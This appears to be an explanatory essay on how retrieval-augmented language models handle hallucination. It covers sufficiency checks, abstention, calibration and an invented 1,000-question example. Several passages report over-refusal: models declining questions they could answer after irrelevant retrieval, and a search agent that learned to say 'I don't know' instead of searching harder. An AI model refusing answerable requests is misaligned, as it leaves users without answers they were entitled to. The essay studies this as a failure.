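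Newer systems learn when to search. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) trains a model using the model's own uncertainty, both with and without evidence. The trained model searched less often than HiPRAG, an earlier search agent, when uncertainty was low, though both searched often when it was high. In one example about a performer's father, the trained model ran a second search to confirm who the father was, whereas HiPRAG found the right performer but named someone else's father.

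None of these methods helps much with self-consistent errors, because the model's uncertainty is probably too low to trigger a search, even if the store has the correct answer.

### Letting the evidence decide whether to answer

Once the system has searched, it can check whether the passages answer the question. A report of the organist's retirement concert is relevant to a question about her birthday but doesn't contain the date. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls passages sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from them. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

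To automate this judgment, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one worked example. The model listed the smaller questions it needed to settle, answered them from the passages, and then gave a yes-or-no verdict. Its verdicts matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. Searching the text for the known correct answer matched them in 81%, but a working system couldn't use that method because it wouldn't have the correct answer.

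The researchers then tested five models on these cases. The passages were sufficient in 63 of them and insufficient in 52.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
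| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

When the passages were insufficient, the models answered wrongly in 15% to 40% of cases instead of declining to answer. The models date from 2024 and the sample is small, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern.

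A system that declined whenever its passages were insufficient would withhold some correct answers. On three larger question sets, the leading models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess. In others, the passages supplied part of the answer and the model produced the rest from its training.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency verdict with the model's own confidence that its answer was right. They used both in a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict hallucinations, and the system declined to answer when the predicted risk was too high. They compared this with using confidence alone to answer the same share of questions. On HotpotQA, the combination made Gemma's answers over 10 percentage points more accurate at the strictest settings. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was over 5 points when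 it answered about 70% of the questions. Adding the verdict did not improve Gemma's accuracy on MuSiQue, a harder set on which it was right only 18.4% of the time.

Training the answering model itself worked less well. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions. For a fifth of them, the passages were insufficient and the target answer was "I don't know." The model's refusals fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The other four fifths of the examples probably taught it to answer every time.

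Reinforcement learning can have the same effect on search agents. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained to search by rewarding correct answers. On 80 questions, correct answers rose from 41.25% to 51.25%, but refusals fell from 18.75% to 3.65%, so wrong answers rose from 40% to about 45%.

Their method gives half a point for "I don't know" if none of the model's sampled attempts at the question is correct. When they applied this reward from the start of training, the model learned to decline instead of searching harder. They therefore mostly withhold the reward until accuracy stops improving, then apply it only to questions on which the model's attempts have settled on a few answers.

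The paper reports an average gain of 15.8 points in "reliability" on four benchmarks. Its definition of reliability works out to accuracy multiplied by (1 + share declined). An agent can score higher by making fewer errors or simply by being more accurate, so the gain alone doesn't show how many wrong answers the method prevented.

A Google product uses the sufficiency check to decide whether to keep searching. Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe it in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*. The system retrieves passages, drafts an answer and checks both against the question. If a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergies and the passages cover only the first two, the system detects that allergies are missing and searches again for "rashes" or "adverse events".

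Google reports that the system answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly when it also had to choose among four document collections. It puts the improvement over standard RAG at up to 34%. It doesn't report how many of the remaining questions the system declined to answer, so the results show better searching but don't show whether the system got better at abstaining.

### What retrieved text does to confidence

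In several experiments, models became more confident even when the retrieved passages didn't help, although they should have become less confident or at least no more confident. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: one that answered closed-book, one told to use a search tool and one trained to use it. They looked only at questions that all three got wrong. On Natural Questions, average confidence in these wrong answers was 0.88 for the closed-book version, 0.90 for the version told to search and 0.95 for the version trained to search. On HotpotQA, the averages were 0.86, 0.91 and 0.97.

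Running code, by contrast, lowered confidence in wrong answers in mathematics, from 0.97 without tools to between 0.87 and 0.89 in the version trained to use them. This is probably because a faulty program often crashes or gives an absurd result, while a search nearly always returns text that looks relevant.

The researchers also trained search agents with a reward similar to RLCR's. RLCR gives correct and wrong answers the same score when the stated confidence is zero, whereas the new reward always gives a correct answer at least one point and a wrong answer at most zero. Training reduced calibration error by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17%, so the overconfidence is at least partly correctable.

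Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested how different kinds of passages affect calibration. They gave two models with eight billion weights each one passage with the right answer, then added two more of various kinds. Irrelevant passages raised average confidence. Passages supporting a wrong answer left confidence about the same, though a careful reader would become less sure on finding that two sources contradicted a third. With these passages, calibration error rose by 32% in one model and 35% in the other.

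The researchers propose that a model should rely on its own memory when passages conflict. But if that memory is false, a single page repeating the error would conflict with the correct pages, and the model would keep its false answer. The proposal also doesn't help with the organist's birthday, because the model has no useful memory of it.

Retrieval can also improve a model's confidence estimates. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* reports Brier scores, where lower is better, for a Llama model on English questions, with confidence measured by agreement between samples. The score was 0.127 without retrieval, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages and 0.026 when one of ten passages contained the answer. Part of the drop to 0.026 is due to higher accuracy, which also lowers the Brier score.

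In the same experiments, models given only irrelevant passages refused many questions that they could answer without any passages. A failed search can therefore cause over-refusal as well as overconfidence. R-Tuning made the over-refusal worse. Fine-tuning on examples with both helpful and unhelpful passages reduced it, because those examples taught the model to answer whenever its memory or the passages contained the answer.

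Results for web-search agents also vary widely. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long searches. Even the best agent was right only 53% of the time when it stated 90–94% confidence. Stated confidence still helped predict accuracy, which was near zero when confidence was below 70% and more than twice the average when it was above 95%.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tested models on a fixed collection of documents. With the same keyword search, calibration error was 12.6% for OpenAI's o3 and 69.0% for GPT-4.1. This large gap suggests that overconfidence depends heavily on the model and that retrieval does not inevitably cause it. A better search tool raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 14.6% to 35.4% but lowered its calibration error only to 54.7%. If GPT-4.1 was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 84% to 90%.

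### An account of 1,000 questions

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose users ask a system 1,000 questions and its store covers 80% of them. The search finds the right page for 90% of those, and the model reads 95% of those pages correctly. The system then gets 684 answers right. If it also answers the other 316 questions and gets them all wrong, 200 of the errors occur because the store lacks the fact, 80 because the search fails, and 36 because the model misreads the page.

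Suppose the system also has a check that stops 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The check will be less effective if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answers. If it is as likely as that model to accept a page about a different person with the same name, it might stop only 20% of wrong answers.

| Invented case | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
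| No check | 684 | 316 | 0 | 32% |
| Check stops 70% of wrong answers | 616 | 95 | 290 | 13% |
| Check stops 20% of wrong answers | 616 | 253 | 132 | 29% |
| Check stops 70%, but 2% of the pages used are false | 603 | 107 | 290 | 15% |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to 1,001.)

The effective check prevents 221 hallucinations, but the users who would have seen them still have no answer. It also withholds 68 right answers. The check that shares the system's mistakes withholds the same 68 but prevents only 63 hallucinations, so it may do more harm than good.

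In the last row, 2% of the answers that would have been right are wrong because they come from false pages, such as the one with the secretary's typo. These answers match their source, so the check treats them like right answers and stops only 10% of them. Their share of all errors rises from about 4% before the check to more than a tenth after it, because the check removes many of the errors it can detect.

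### Removed or only moved?

In this example, the store and the check together remove most of the false statements that users would otherwise see. The remaining errors occur in different parts of the system, and some are easier to find and fix than a falsehood stored in a model's weights, which nobody can look up and edit directly.

A mistake on a stored page is the easiest of these errors to correct, but it is harder to notice. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, passages can be sufficient even if the answer they contain is false, so the sufficiency check won't catch the secretary's typo. To find it, someone has to compare the page with another source, such as the baptism register.

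Outdated pages cause the same problem, although they were once true. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) mentions a question about how many food allergens require labelling in the United States. The answer has been nine since sesame joined the list in 2023. A page from 2022 that lists eight looks sufficient to answer the question, so a model can read it correctly and still give a false answer. However, pages often have dates, unlike facts in a model's weights, so a program can flag old pages for review.

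Entries that a program extracted from text can be false even when the text is true. If each entry links to its source sentence, a person or another model can compare the two. But the database that Zhao and colleagues built for their LMLM has 54.6 million entries, and one person would need more than a century to check them all at one minute each. A maintainer can realistically check only samples and entries that users report. Correcting an entry is easy unless the same error also appears under another relation name.

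If the system searched for the organist's surname and found her cousin, a developer can see both the bad query and the page in the log. The developer can then add her full name to the index or change how the system writes queries. Tracing the error this way is much easier than explaining why a closed-book model produced a date. An automatic check may still miss the error, because the cousin's page contains a plausible birthday.

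Misreadings are easier to detect than false memories but not much easier to correct. Anyone can compare the answer with the cited page, and checkers like the one in HalluHard can do this automatically with moderate accuracy. But the error comes from the model, so correcting the page doesn't help. The developer can shorten the passages or have another model verify the answer, but a lasting fix may require retraining.

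An error in stated confidence is harder to detect than a false date, because a single wrong answer doesn't prove that a confidence of 0.9 was too high. To find and correct the error, a developer needs many answers that have been checked for accuracy, and may need new ones after a model update or when users ask different questions.

Over-refusals are perhaps the easiest errors to overlook. A user who gets a wrong birthday may discover the mistake, but one who gets "I don't know" can't tell whether the system had the date. Developers can find over-refusals only by testing questions that the system could answer. Lowering the threshold for answering corrects some of them but also causes more hallucinations.

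### Claims that no store contains

Many useful answers don't appear on any page. If the parish page gives the organist's birth date as 12 March 1931 and her retirement date as June 1996, a reader can work out that she retired at 65, even if the page doesn't mention her age. In one of Google's examples, the question is how much longer the final episode of *M\*A\*S\*H* ran than the final episode of *Cheers*. The system finds running times of 150 and about 98 minutes and has to subtract them.

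A store supplies the facts needed to answer such questions, but the model still has to combine them correctly. Joren and colleagues found cases where the passages contained all the necessary information and the model still got the arithmetic wrong or failed to connect several facts. These errors are still fairly easy to detect, because a program can check a subtraction and a reader can follow a short chain of facts.

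Explanations and summaries are harder to check. Suppose one page reports that the organist retired in 1996 and another that her church closed that year. A model might write that she retired because the church closed. A check that tests each fact against its citation could pass this sentence, even though neither page supports the causal claim. Retrieving more pages won't correct the mistake unless someone has recorded why she retired.

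Agreement between samples may not reveal the mistake either, because the explanation is so natural that the model might give it every time. Joren and colleagues tested only question answering and note that models may behave differently when they summarize, so there is little evidence on how well a sufficiency check works for longer writing, where people most need help with checking.

### What filtering alone can achieve

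When the store has no answer, the system can only use the model's own memory or decline. Guo and Li show what filtering can achieve in that case. Suppose a model must accept or reject claims about random facts, and let a be the share of true claims it rejects and b the share of false claims it accepts. When true claims are rare among plausible ones, the memory it needs per fact is at least

(1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/b) + a · log₂(a/(1 − b)) bits

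A model that rejects no true claims faces the same requirement as a Bloom filter, and 6.6 bits per fact allow it a false-positive rate of 1%. To accept only 0.1% of false claims with the same memory, it must reject at least a quarter of the true ones. This limit applies whether the model decides using token probabilities, a calibrated score or a long chain of checks, as long as they all rely on the same weights. Raising the threshold for accepting a claim therefore reduces hallucinations but increases over-refusals.

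Real models may use their memory less efficiently than the theory allows, so better training can sometimes reduce both hallucinations and refusals. Checking a model's answers can also work better if the checker has information that the model's weights lack. A second model can add facts that the first one lacks, and a checker that can open a parish page can compare an organist's birthday with the date given there. For facts in the store, the combined system can therefore reduce hallucinations without refusing more often. If the birthday isn't in the store, a stricter filter can only make the system refuse more often.
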